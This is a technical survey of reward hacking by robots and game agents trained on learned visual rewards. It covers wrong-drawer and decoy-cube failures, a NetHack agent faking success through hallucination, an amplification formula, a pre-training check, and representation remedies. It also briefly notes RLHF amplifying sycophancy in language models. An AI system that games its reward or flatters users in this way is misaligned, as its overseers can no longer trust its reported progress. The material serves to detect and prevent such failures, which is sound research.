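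VICE keeps training the classifier while the robot learns. After each round, it adds the states that the robot has visited to the training set and labels them all as failures. Suppose the robot finds a pose to which the classifier wrongly assigns a success probability of 0.9, which earns a reward of log 0.9 = −0.11. Once further training lowers the probability to 0.01, the reward drops to −4.6, and the robot has to look for another way to earn reward.

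The robot's real successes also receive the failure label, but they resemble the user's success examples. If an image is equally common among the user's successes and the robot's supposed failures, the best estimate is 0.5 and the reward is −0.69, still far above the −4.6 for the false pose.

This correction works only if a false success looks different from a real one. If a hand in front of an object produces the same image as a hand around it, the classifier gives both the same probability of success, however long it trains. VICE can therefore remove false successes that look unusual, but not a version of the 2017 grasp that looks exactly like a real one. A second camera or a touch sensor would provide the information needed to tell the two apart.

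Singh and colleagues add human judgement to VICE. At regular intervals, their system picks the state that the classifier rated most likely to be a success since the last request, and asks a person whether the task is complete. They found this more effective than asking about the states the classifier was least certain about, because the aim is to catch false successes. A training run needed only 25 to 75 answers, and real robots took one to four hours to learn to push mugs onto a coaster, place books on a shelf and drape cloth.

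However, the person answers from an image, so they could say "yes" to a convincing false grasp, which would then become a new example of success. Someone standing beside the robot could look at the object directly.

Later projects treat exploitation as a known risk. *REBOOT* (2023), a system for training robot hands, warns that a robot can learn to manipulate an object in a way that fools the classifier, and cites earlier work. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, describes the same danger and offers VICE as an option. Both passages are expert warnings about what can happen, not reports of further documented cases.

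Christiano and colleagues observed a related failure in the video game Pong. When they trained the reward network only on early clips and then left it fixed, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which produced extremely long rallies. They fixed this by collecting new human feedback during training. The agent exploited an incomplete reward, but the picture was not misleading because the rallies were real.

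### Light, cameras and backgrounds

No robot in these cases learned to earn reward by changing the lighting, moving a camera or making the background move. None learned to copy the arm's pose from a goal picture either, although the VIP formula would reward that. The gripper case involves occlusion, the nuisance change that an ordinary robot arm can cause most easily.

Two accounts collected by Dharna and colleagues are closer examples of a learner changing what appears on screen, but both involve games. In NetHack, a text-based dungeon game, an agent had to reach a character called the Oracle several levels below the start. It learned to stay on the first level and to kill and eat a monster called a yellow mold. Eating the mold made the agent's character hallucinate, so the monsters on screen kept changing into random others. When a nearby monster happened to appear as the Oracle, the environment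 recorded a success.

The agent reached a success rate of 40 percent this way, and the researchers discovered the trick when they examined its runs. This case provides the evidence that the robot cases lack, namely a high reward, proof that the task had failed, and a description of the false appearance. Earlier algorithms had not found the trick. The researchers suspected that their agent did because it explored the game more thoroughly, which suggests that a stronger learner may exploit a reward that weaker ones did not.

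In the other account, a programmer trained an agent to explore Pokémon Red by rewarding it whenever the screen differed enough from all the screens it had stored. The agent left the first room as intended but then stayed in a part of the starting town with moving water, flowers and characters. The animation kept producing new screens, so the agent earned more reward by standing there than by travelling. Raising the threshold for counting a screen as new solved the problem.

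The Pokémon agent could stay where the animation was visible, even though it did not cause the animation. Similarly, a robot with a camera on its wrist can turn the camera towards a moving background.

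## Training runs against a fixed visual reward

Researchers can test what a robot learns from a visual reward by training some copies of a policy on that reward and others on the true state of the task, then measuring what each copy does without relying on the camera. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment with simulated robots and several learned rewards. They kept each reward model frozen, trained policies on its scores, and took the outcomes from the simulator, which records the position of every object. The false progress they studied came from acting on the wrong object, such as opening the drawer above the one named in the instruction.

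### Opening the wrong drawer

In the main task, a robot arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further and does not complete the task. In most of the other failures, the robot makes little progress with any drawer.

The robot started with a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into short sequences of movements. Trained only on demonstrations, this policy succeeded in 17.2 percent of 512 test executions and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1 percent. Luo and colleagues then trained copies of it by reinforcement learning, in 40 rounds of 126 executions each. One group of copies was rewarded at the end of each execution with Robometer's success probability, based on eight frames. A control group was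 rewarded with the true completion, the distance the middle drawer had opened as a fraction of 54 millimetres.

The table gives the changes after training in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals that account for variation between training runs and between test executions.

| Reward during training | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
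| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| Robometer's own recipe | 3 | +5.7 ± 3.2 | +11.1 ± 3.4 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

The robot became better at the task with all three learned rewards, but it also opened the wrong drawer more often. With the true reward, only success clearly increased.

Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five Robometer runs and changed by −0.4 to +4.1 points in the five control runs. Because the two ranges do not overlap, an exact permutation test gives p = 0.008, the lowest value possible with five runs on each side. Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison with three more runs per reward on a second machine. Across all eight runs each, Robometer produced 8.3 ± 3.3 points more wrong-object failures than the true reward. The task, starting policy and training algorithm were the same, so the difference must come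 from the reward.

The third row of the table uses the reward that Liang and colleagues, who built Robometer, designed for training real robots. At each step, the robot receives Robometer's progress estimate, between 0 and 1, minus a penalty of 1. The execution ends as soon as the success probability exceeds 0.6, so finishing early avoids further penalties. In a separate set of 4,464 drawer executions, 89 percent of wrong-object failures crossed this threshold, but only 73 percent of real successes did. The wrong-object failures also crossed it earlier, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for real successes.

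Luo and colleagues also tested a second drawer layout, starting from a policy that had already been exposed to both reward models. Training with Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8 points. Wrong-object failures were 5.3 ± 2.8 points more common than under a true reward. The team also compared 2,560 pairs of executions from before and after training. In 302 pairs, a failure of another kind than wrong-object became a success, and in 189 such a failure became a wrong-object failure. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and only 50 wrong-object failures became successes. The robot had mostly learned to pull drawers in cases where it had previously achieved little, but it did not reliably pull the right one.

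### Results on physical robots

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies from the first drawer layout on a Franka Research 3 robot arm, without further training. The initial policy had 120 trials, and the three policies from each reward had 40 trials each.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

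The rate of wrong-object failures was 14.2 percentage points higher for the Robometer policies than for the control policies, with a 95 percent interval from 4 to 25 points. Each of the three Robometer policies had 9 to 11 such failures in 40 trials, compared with 3 to 5 for the control policies. The interval is wide, but the direction of the difference matches the simulation. Because the robot learned the behaviour in simulation, these trials show that it carries over to a real cabinet, but not how a robot would learn from real camera images.

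Liang and colleagues provide some evidence on that question from training a real robot arm to put a bowl on a table. When they used RoboReward to judge success, it labeled 51 executions successful, but 45 of them had failed. Many of these failures involved an object other than the bowl. The policy's success rate still rose from 20 to 55 percent, so an engineer who looked only at that rate would have seen an improvement here too.

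In a second task, the robot had to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put on the lid. RoboReward often gave full marks when the corn landed near the pot. After training, the robot often dropped the corn elsewhere in the dish rack, and overall success stayed at 20 percent. The reward failed to correct this mistake, which the initial policy had also made. Liang and colleagues do not report how often it occurred before and after training, so it is unclear whether the reward made it more common.

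Robometer did much better in the bowl task, with 18 correct detections of success and no false ones. The drawer task may be harder for it because the right and wrong objects look alike and differ mainly in position. During training, Liang and colleagues showed Robometer videos paired with instructions for other tasks and labeled the progress as zero. A video of a robot lifting a cup is easy to reject when the instruction is to open a drawer, so such pairs give the model little practice at telling apart two drawers in the same cabinet.

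### Why the usual checks pass

Engineers usually check whether a reward model separates successes from failures on recordings, and whether the robot's success rate rises during training. Some evidence supports the first check. In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out recordings and the task success of the policies trained with it, but they did not separately count failures involving the wrong object.

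Robometer passed the accuracy check on the drawer task. Luo and colleagues measured accuracy with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On the initial policy's executions, the AUROC was 0.850 when successes were compared with all failures, but only 0.539 when they were compared with wrong-object failures.

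The overall figure is high because most failures are easy to recognize. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer and 352 were of other kinds. Robometer separated successes from those other failures with an AUROC of 0.914. The overall value is the weighted average:

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850.

If every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success, the first term would have been zero and the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. The ranking was partly reversed in the second drawer layout. Across all executions in that study, the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures was 0.372, which is below chance, while the overall AUROC was 0.813. Of the 16 highest-scoring executions, 13 were wrong-object failures.

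To find the cause, Luo and colleagues scored the same videos again with different instructions. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", almost all scores fell close to zero, so Robometer was using the instruction to identify the kind of task. When the instruction named the top drawer, the average score for videos of the robot opening the middle drawer rose from 0.68 to 0.75, when it should have fallen, and the average for videos of the top drawer went from 0.62 to 0.60. RoboReward-8B also gave the middle-drawer videos the higher average. The general-purpose models in RRM-Bench-1K had a similar weakness with objects placed at the wrong destination.

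The drawer task passes the second check because success does rise. The check would have caught the fault in the nut-assembly task of Gumbsch and colleagues, where the visual reward increased but the robot never succeeded. To find the fault in the drawer task, an engineer would have to count wrong-object failures separately or notice that the true reward produced more success.

### The amplification rule

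A standard reinforcement learning formula explains why successes and wrong-object failures both became more common in the drawer results, even though Robometer's average score was slightly higher for successes (0.64) than for wrong-object failures (0.61).

When training starts from a policy that already works to some extent, designers often limit how far the new policy may move from the old one. In the usual mathematical version, training maximizes

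average reward − β × KL(new policy, old policy).

The KL divergence measures how much the probabilities of different executions have changed. It is zero if they have not changed and positive otherwise. A small β allows large changes, so 1/β measures the strength of the optimization.

Let p₀(τ) be the probability of an execution τ under the old policy, and r(τ) its reward. Define a new distribution q by multiplying each probability by an exponential weight:

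q(τ) = p₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting q into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β × KL(new policy, q).

The first term does not depend on the new policy, and the second is never positive. The best policy therefore produces executions with exactly the probabilities in q. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain this result for language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Researchers call q an exponential tilt of the old policy because it shifts probability towards executions with high rewards.

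Adding up all executions with the same outcome gives

new share = old share × (average weight for that outcome) / (average weight over all executions).

When the optimization is weak, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the formula becomes

new share ≈ old share × [1 + (mean reward for that outcome − overall mean reward)/β].

An outcome therefore becomes more common at first if its mean reward is above the overall mean, even if it doesn't score higher than success. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for language models that learn to agree with users' false beliefs.

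In the drawer task, for example, the overall mean reward was 0.32, which implies a mean of about 0.18 for the other failures. The next table uses a tilt strength of 1, so each outcome's weight is e raised to its mean reward.

| Outcome | Old share | Mean reward | Weight | Share × weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.172 | 0.64 | 1.90 | 0.326 | 23% |
| Wrong-object failure | 0.141 | 0.61 | 1.84 | 0.260 | 18% |
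| Other failure | 0.687 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.822 | 58% |

Dividing each product by the sum of the products, 1.408, gives the new shares. Successes and wrong-object failures both gain share from the other failures, which made up more than two thirds of the old executions and scored much lower.

Using one mean score for each outcome is a simplification, because the exact formula averages the weights of individual executions. Suppose half of the executions with some outcome score 0 and half score 1. At a tilt strength of 1, their average weight is 1.86, compared with 1.65 for an execution that scores the mean of 0.5. At a strength of 5, the two weights are 75 and 12. Under strong optimization, a few executions with very high scores can therefore matter more than the mean score.

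Luo and colleagues used the individual scores and chose the tilt strength that matched the increase in reward during training. For the first drawer layout, the formula predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The formula underestimates the increase in wrong-object failures, probably because it can only make existing behaviours more or less common, while training can also create new ones.

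The rule also implies that training should not amplify wrong-object failures if the reward scores them below the mean. For the second layout, Luo and colleagues trained policies using a success classifier, itself trained on simulator labels, as the reward. It gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.05, compared with 0.12 over all executions. Success rose by 15.8 points, and wrong-object failures changed by −1.2 ± 2.6.

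### Stronger optimization

The order of the two highest-scoring outcomes matters more as optimization becomes stronger. Successes had the higher mean score in the first drawer layout, but in the second, wrong-object failures averaged 0.70 and successes 0.63. The next table extends the calculation with outcome means to both layouts. It illustrates the formula and does not predict the results of particular training runs.

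| Tilt strength | Layout 1: success / wrong object | Layout 2: success / wrong object |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 17% / 14% | 23% / 17% |
| 1 | 23% / 18% | 30% / 23% |
| 5 | 47% / 34% | 45% / 46% |
| 20 | 69% / 31% | 25% / 75% |
| 50 | 85% / 15% | 4% / 96% |

In the second layout, success rises and then collapses. An engineer who stopped training at a strength of 5 would see success almost double, even though the robot would now open the wrong drawer just as often.

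Luo and colleagues observed a collapse of this kind with a simpler policy, which could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs for the frozen diffusion network. In one drawer run with Robometer, successes fell from 12 to 4 of 64 executions, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the 20 training runs with this policy. They could calculate a prediction for 26 settings, and across these the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success.

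Some of those 20 runs used LIV, a reward based on the similarity between the final image and the instruction. When the robot had to stack a red cube with a blue cube nearby, it stacked the blue cube more often after training in all four LIV runs. Wrong-object failures did not clearly increase in any LIV run in the drawer task or when the second cube was nearly red. Testing a reward in a single scene therefore can't show that it is safe.

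### Predictions for two cubes

The stacking task was a harder test of the rule because Luo and colleagues made their predictions before training. The robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stood nearby. Its initial policy mostly chose a cube by position, whatever its colour. Training could therefore make the robot favour one position, and it would then more often choose the cube that stood there.

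Robometer's scores also depended more on position than on the difference between the red and near-red cubes.

| Position of the stacked cube | Mean score, red target | Mean score, near-red decoy |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Second | 0.73 | 0.67 |

When the target is in the first position and the decoy in the second, stacking the decoy earns a reward of 0.67 and stacking the target earns 0.55, so the rule predicts more wrong stacks. When the cubes are swapped, stacking the target earns 0.73 and stacking the decoy earns 0.52, so it predicts fewer.

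In a third set-up, the target was in the first position, and the decoy was sometimes near-red and sometimes blue. Robometer gave stacks of the blue cube low scores, averaging 0.17 from the second position. Because the policy tends to choose the same position for both decoys, the low scores for the blue cube should also make it less likely to stack the near-red one. The first position scored better on average across both decoys, so Luo and colleagues predicted no amplification.

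| Set-up | Prediction | Wrong-object stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy | More | 20% → 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions held, with three training runs in each set-up. In the first, training on the true reward eliminated wrong-object stacks, so the difference between the two rewards was 68.8 points. In the other two, training on Robometer raised success to 88 and 84 percent. Swapping the two cubes was enough to make the robot stack the wrong one in most executions, although an engineer who had tested only the second set-up would have had good reason to trust the reward.

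### A check before training

Because the rule needs only executions of the initial policy, Luo and colleagues turned it into a check that an engineer can make before training:

1. Run the initial policy once on the test conditions.
2. Label each execution as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every execution with the reward that will train the robot.
4. Compare the mean reward of the wrong-object failures with that of the executions they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

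The check took 120 to 512 executions in the studies, compared with 5,040 for one training run. A program can assign the labels in a simulator, but on a physical robot a person has to assign them by watching the videos, though only for this one set of executions.

The check's predictions were correct in all nine studies of the full policy, including two with a modified reward that scored images after the unnamed objects had been put back. Seven predictions were made before training. The other two were made afterwards and concern the main Robometer runs in the drawer task, so those runs helped to explain the effect but did not test the check independently.

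Step 4 requires a judgement about which executions compete. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other execution, so it is compared with the mean of all executions. In the stacking task, it competes mainly with a correct stack, so it is compared with successes. Comparing it with all executions would have given the wrong prediction when the target stood in the second position. Decoy stacks averaged 0.52 and all executions averaged 0.34, which would have predicted more decoy stacks, but training removed them. Applying the check to a new task therefore requires knowing how the initial policy chooses between objects.

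The check can also miss a rare behaviour. If the initial policy produces a false success in 1 percent of its executions, a sample of 120 has a 30 percent chance of containing none. Training involves thousands of executions, which give the policy many more chances to find the behaviour.

If the check predicts amplification, stopping training early helps little. In the second drawer layout, wrong-object failures rose by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points after 10, 20, 30 and 40 rounds, while success also rose throughout. Training for fewer rounds therefore reduced the gain in success as well as the increase in failures.

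### From wrong objects to misleading images

When a robot opens the wrong drawer, it makes a real change in the world, and the reward credits that change to the wrong task. CriticHack therefore provides strong evidence that robots can learn to earn reward for false progress through their own actions, but it does not test nuisance changes such as lighting, occlusion or camera motion. It covers two tasks, both with a tempting wrong object within reach.

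The experiments also do not test an image-difference reward directly. Robometer mostly gave one score at the end of an execution, based on the last eight frames. Only Robometer's own recipe used progress estimates for individual steps, and Luo and colleagues added these up and gave the total as a reward at the end. A reward for increases in Robometer's score would probably favour similar executions, because without discounting the increases add up to the final score minus the first. The timing of the rewards could still change what the robot learns.

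The same check could be applied to occlusion, although nobody has tested this. An engineer would label the failures in which the arm hides the cube from the reward camera at the end, using a second camera or the simulator to locate the cube. If these failures averaged 0.45 and the executions they compete with averaged 0.32, the rule would predict more of these failures. For a wrist camera, the engineer would instead label failures in which the robot has turned the camera away from the cube. If the reward were given at every timestep, the score in step 3 would be the execution's total reward, discounted as in training.

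A high average would not prove that hiding the cube caused the high score, because the arm often hides the cube just before a grasp, so these executions may also have made more real progress. Scoring the same executions from a camera with a clear view would help separate the two explanations, provided the reward model works equally well from both angles.

The check could also give a false alarm if someone happened to switch on a lamp during some failed executions, raising their scores. The formula assumes that training can make any execution more common, but training cannot do this for changes outside the robot's control. The engineer should therefore compare executions under the same lighting, or leave out differences that the robot's actions cannot produce.

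## Remedies in the training images and the representation

If a check before training predicts that a robot will learn to earn reward for false progress, the engineer has to change the reward. One group of remedies keeps camera images as the input and changes what the network learns to extract from them. Some of these remedies have made scores steadier, and others have produced better policies. A better policy does not imply a steadier score, because simulated robots usually learn under fixed lights and cameras, and a reward model can help them learn without becoming less sensitive to changes in either.

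### Altering the training images

The simplest remedy is augmentation, in which the engineer alters training images at random and keeps their labels. If a picture has the label 0.4 whether it is dark or bright, brightness does not help the network predict the label.

For a reward computed from two images, it matters whether both receive the same alteration. Suppose a before-and-after comparator outputs

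true progress + k × (brightness after − brightness before),

where k is its unwanted sensitivity to light. If the original images are equally bright and the engineer brightens both by the same amount, the bracket is zero in every training pair. The training error is then the same for every k, so training has no reason to reduce it, and the comparator may still pay for a lamp that comes on between the two images. If the engineer brightens each image by its own random amount, the average squared error gains the term k² × v, where v is the variance of the difference in brightness. Only k = 0 removes that term.

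The most direct way to train a reward model to ignore lighting is to give it pairs of images that show the same moment under different light, labelled as zero progress. Brightening one image in each of Robo-Dopamine's zero-labelled pairs would produce such pairs.

Strong alterations can also hide real evidence. If the task is to turn on a stove, the burner's glow may be the best sign of success, and random brightness changes would train the network to ignore it. Random colour changes could erase the difference between a red cube and a near-red decoy. An engineer therefore has to choose alterations that suit the task and leave some pairs unaltered.

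RARM matches short clips of an execution to a single demonstration. Yang and colleagues train it on ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles. It learns to give a high score to two clips from the same stretch of a video, and a low score if one clip comes from elsewhere, from another video or is played backwards. Each clip gets its own random crop and colour change, so matching clips can look different. This should help when the robot works under different light from the demonstration.

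All five frames of a clip receive the same augmentation, so RARM is never trained on lighting that changes within a clip. Switching a lamp on or off affects only the few clips that span the change, which limits the resulting error. The tests of RARM's components did not include a version trained without augmentation, so the effect of augmentation is unknown.

The training for *Rewarding DINO* varies the camera instead. The model receives two pictures of each state, one from a gripper camera in a random position and one from a randomly chosen second camera. It learns to rank pairs of states by a hand-written reward. If y is 1 when the first state is better and −1 when the second is, and Δs is the first score minus the second, the loss for a pair is

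log(1 + exp(−yΔs/τ)),

where τ sets how sharply errors count. The training leaves out pairs with equal rewards, so the model never practises on one state seen from two cameras. It can learn to ignore the camera only indirectly, from pairs of different states seen from different positions.

In the accuracy test, the same cameras captured both states in a pair, and the results used the best camera arrangement for each task. The model ranked more than 80 percent of pairs correctly when their true rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7. The test did not measure accuracy when the camera moves between two moments. The model also helped simulated robots learn tasks that most of them could not learn from a success signal alone, but it was not compared with a model trained on fixed cameras.

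Crops, tints and new camera positions do not teach a network about distractors. An engineer could paste extra objects or backgrounds into the training images, and would again have to change them between the two images of some pairs. The network would then learn that a blue block may appear or disappear without any progress. The training set would still need recordings of failures in which a robot grasps the blue block instead of the correct object and puts it in the bowl, because pasting does not produce them.

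### Giving the network the camera's position

A second approach gives the network the camera's position, so the network doesn't have to infer it from the picture. Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AnyviewMeter* that a cube resting on another cube can look like a cube standing behind it. Which of the two a picture shows depends on the camera's position.

Their system adds a line of sight to each patch of the image. If c is the camera's position and d the direction in which the patch lies, the line is described by six numbers:

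ray = (d, c × d),

where × is the cross product of two vectors. An image of 256 by 256 pixels gives an 8 by 8 grid of patches and therefore 64 rays. Tu and colleagues start from Robometer, freeze its original weights and train a small set of additional ones for each task.

In a simulated cube-picking task, this model was compared with an otherwise identical one that had the same single-camera images and training budget but no rays. When the test camera had a narrower field of view than the training cameras, adding rays reduced the average error in estimated progress from 0.117 to 0.092, or by 21 percent. In three other groups of camera positions, it reduced the error by 14 to 27 percent.

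The improvement was largest for camera directions that the model had seen in training, so much of the gain may reflect a better fit to the task. A more direct measure of viewpoint sensitivity is the standard deviation, across cameras, of the estimates for one state. It was 0.041 to 0.057 without rays and 0.034 to 0.048 with them, about a sixth lower at each end of the range.

Tu and colleagues also process images from two cameras together. Robometer processes its input in order, so the second camera's frame can use information from the first camera's frame at the same instant, but the first can't use the second. Tu and colleagues' new attention rule lets each frame use the other while keeping future frames hidden. It also stops a frame from using its own progress summary, so the only summary it can use from that instant is the other camera's.

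Across four simulated tasks, the joint estimates had 41 to 69 percent less error than the average of two separate estimates from models without rays. The average errors on the cube-picking task, for cameras far from the training directions, show where the improvement came from.

| Version | Average error |
|---|---|
| One camera, no rays | 0.099 |
| Two cameras, separate estimates averaged | 0.101 |
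| Two cameras processed together | 0.049 |
| New attention rule added | 0.037 |
| Camera rays added | 0.034 |

Averaging did not help. Processing the cameras together accounts for about 77 percent of the reduction from 0.101 to 0.034, the attention rule for 18 percent and the rays for 5 percent. The attention rule's share includes the effect of a longer training run. Tu and colleagues trained each version only once, so the small differences could be due to chance. The second camera also stayed still throughout, so the model had a steady view whenever the first camera moved.

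On three real tasks with one fixed and one wrist camera, processing the two views jointly lowered the average error from 0.103 to 0.081. The labels rose steadily with time, so a network could have predicted them by counting frames. To prevent this, Tu and colleagues played many training clips backwards, froze others partway and made some step back before continuing, adjusting the labels to match. All the real recordings were demonstrations without failures, and nobody has yet trained a policy on AnyviewMeter's estimates, so the evidence for the model is limited to the improved accuracy of those estimates.

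Camera rays suit a wrist camera best. Its pose can be recorded with every frame, so the rays stay correct as the arm moves. If someone bumps a camera on a tripod, the rays describe its old position until it is recalibrated. Tu and colleagues have not measured how much this error matters. The rays also contain no information about lighting or which object the robot should move.

### Swapping scene and view codes

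MARVL takes the opposite approach and removes the viewpoint from the embedding. Zhou and colleagues start with two copies of a small CLIP image encoder, one to produce a scene code and the other to produce a view code. A decoder then reconstructs images from the two codes.

The codes come from different pictures. To rebuild scene A from camera 1, the decoder receives the scene code of A from camera 2 and the view code of another scene, B, from camera 1. This works only if the scene code describes A whichever camera filmed it, and the view code describes camera 1 whatever it was filming. A further penalty,

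1 − cos(scene code from camera 1, scene code from camera 2),

pushes the two codes for the same scene together. After training, Zhou and colleagues discard the view encoder and compute the reward from the scene code.

The training images varied the scene and the camera, so training does nothing to remove lighting from the scene code. Distractors also stay in the code because they are part of the scene. Occlusion is a harder problem. If the arm hides the cube from camera 1 but not from camera 2, the two scene codes can match only if the network estimates the hidden cube's position or leaves the cube out of both codes.

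Policies learned less well when Zhou and colleagues replaced the retrained encoder with the original CLIP, and much less well in Panda-Gym, a second simulator with a different robot arm and look. But the camera apparently stayed in place during each training run, so ignoring camera changes would not by itself have helped. The retraining also taught the encoder to match robot images to their instructions, which more likely caused the gain, but the ablation removes both effects and so cannot separate them.

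In another test, policies for pressing a button and opening a drawer reached high success rates from each of three camera positions. This shows that the reward works from several viewpoints, but the test included no comparison with the original encoder.

### Projection onto the path to the goal

Projection keeps the part of an embedding that lies along a chosen direction and shrinks the rest. Rocamonde and colleagues, who trained a simulated humanoid with CLIP rewards, take the direction from two sentences. One describes the goal, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and the other describes the neutral scene, "a humanoid robot". They call the method goal-baseline regularization. If s, g and b are the embeddings of the image, the goal sentence and the neutral sentence, each scaled to length 1, the reward is

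r = 1 − ½‖α proj(s) + (1 − α)s − g‖²,

where proj(s) is the point nearest to s on the line through b and g. With α = 0, the formula reduces to the ordinary cosine reward, because ‖s − g‖² = 2 − 2 cos(s, g). With α = 1, only the position along the line counts. Rocamonde and colleagues usually got the best results in between, since the line between two sentences may miss something that matters.

The method was tested on two simple simulated tasks, balancing a pole and driving a car up a hill. Projection made little difference to the pole reward. When the hill and the car had realistic textures, increasing the projection strength, α, made the reward follow the slope more closely, and policies succeeded every time for most values of α. No policy learned the task on the untextured hill. Varying α isolates the effect of projection on the shape of the reward, but the policies' success gives little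 evidence that they needed projection.

Zhou and colleagues take the direction from two images instead. Let e be the embedding of the current image and d the difference between the goal and start embeddings. They compute

c = ⟨e − e_start, d⟩ / ‖d‖²

and replace e with

e′ = e_start + αcd + (1 − α)(e − e_start).

The number c is 0 at the start and 1 at the goal. The part of the change along d stays the same, and the part perpendicular to d is multiplied by 1 − α, so α = 0.9 shrinks it to a tenth. They project the instruction in a similar way, using "robot arm" as the neutral text. The reward is the cosine between the two results.

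Shrinking the perpendicular component helps a cosine reward because background clutter makes the image vector longer without bringing it closer to the instruction's vector. Suppose an image vector of length 1 points in the same direction as the instruction's vector, so the cosine is 1. If clutter adds a perpendicular component of 0.5, the cosine falls to 1/√1.25 = 0.89, even though task progress has not changed. With α = 0.9, that component shrinks to 0.05 and the cosine stays above 0.99.

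Projection cannot remove a nuisance change that lies partly along the path from start to goal. Consider the lamp example with full projection (α = 1) in the distance reward. With the daylight goal picture at (1, 0), the path runs along the task axis, so switching on the lamp adds no reward. With the evening picture at (1, 1), the path runs diagonally. Switching on the lamp then moves the scene to (0, 0.8), which is 0.8/√2 = 0.57 along the diagonal, while completing half the task moves it only 0.5/√2 = 0.35.

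| Change from the start | Evening goal, no projection | Evening goal, projection | Daylight goal, no projection | Daylight goal, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on | +0.39 | +0.57 | −0.28 | 0 |
| Half the task | +0.30 | +0.35 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Whole task | +0.41 | +0.71 | +1.00 | +1.00 |

With the evening picture, projection increases the lamp's advantage over half the task, from 1.3 times the reward to 1.6 times.

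Zhou and colleagues prove that their projection improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 1/(1 − α)², which is 100 for α = 0.9. The proof counts only the perpendicular part as noise and assumes that c rises with task progress on average. In the evening example, c is the average of the progress number and the lighting number, so the assumption holds if lighting varies independently of progress, even though the lamp alone still raises c by 0.4.

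The arm causes the same problem if it is at rest in the start picture but above the bowl in the goal picture. Its movement then lies partly along the path from start to goal, so an empty reach still earns credit after projection. The goal picture must therefore still match the starting conditions. The two-sentence method avoids this mismatch because it has no goal picture, but a change of light could still move the image embedding along the line between the sentences.

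MARVL divides each task into stages, each with its own goal picture. In one version, an image-editing model produced these pictures. Robots learned faster with the edited pictures than with pictures taken from the simulator, but their progress varied more, which Zhou and colleagues attribute mainly to visual artefacts and geometric errors. Any artefact in a goal picture becomes part of d, so projection keeps it.

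On successful executions, the projected reward rose steadily, while the raw CLIP reward fluctuated. In runs where the policy also received the true success reward, removing either the projection or the stages slowed learning but did not change the final success rate. The ablation did not test whether projection keeps a lamp or a moving background from affecting the reward.

### Separating task changes from other changes

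DiTaR uses the instruction to decide which visual changes matter. Li and colleagues train it on five-frame clips in two stages:

1. A first encoder compresses the clip into a short code. A decoder then reconstructs the later part of the clip from the earlier part, the code and the instruction. The code has room for only four vectors of 32 numbers, so it should not repeat what the instruction already provides. It should hold other information, such as changes in light or camera angle.
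2. Li and colleagues freeze the first encoder and the decoder, and replace the decoder's instruction with a second code. Only the second encoder learns in this stage, and it has to recover from the video what the instruction had provided.

The reward uses only the second code. Nobody labels changes as relevant or irrelevant, so the separation depends on what an instruction helps to predict. "Put the cube in the bowl" does not specify how far the cube moves in a given clip, so some of that movement may end up in the first code. The reverse error is also possible with head-mounted cameras, which supplied 38 percent of the training videos. If the camera usually tilts the same way when a robot opens a drawer, the instruction helps to predict the tilt, which may then enter the second code.

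Another network learns how the second code usually develops, given the preceding frames and the instruction. If e is this network's prediction error, the compatibility score and the reward are

φ = exp(−e) and r = φ(now) − φ(four steps earlier).

If the error falls from 0.5 to 0.3, φ rises from 0.61 to 0.74 and the robot receives a reward of 0.13. A robot that follows the learned pattern perfectly from the start receives almost no reward, because φ stays high throughout.

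If φ rises when a lamp comes on, the robot earns the increase at each of the next four steps, until the earlier frame in the comparison is also lit. It loses the same amount when the lamp goes off.

When training a policy, Li and colleagues add this reward to the benchmark's true success reward and a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states. The table gives final success rates in percent. All the policies received the true reward and the bonus, and only the learned reward differed.

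| Learned reward | MetaWorld, 12 tasks | ManiSkill, 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 | 74.6 |
| VIPER | 39.9 | 40.9 |
| Diffusion Reward | 13.1 | 30.8 |
| ReWiND | 65.2 | 55.0 |
| DiTaR with a one-stage code | 67.2 | not tested |
| DiTaR | 94.3 | 87.5 |

In five of the six comparisons, the robot did worse with the rival rewards than with no learned reward. Adding an inaccurate reward can evidently do harm even when the true reward is kept in training, as reward-shaping theory would predict for additions that lack the protected form.

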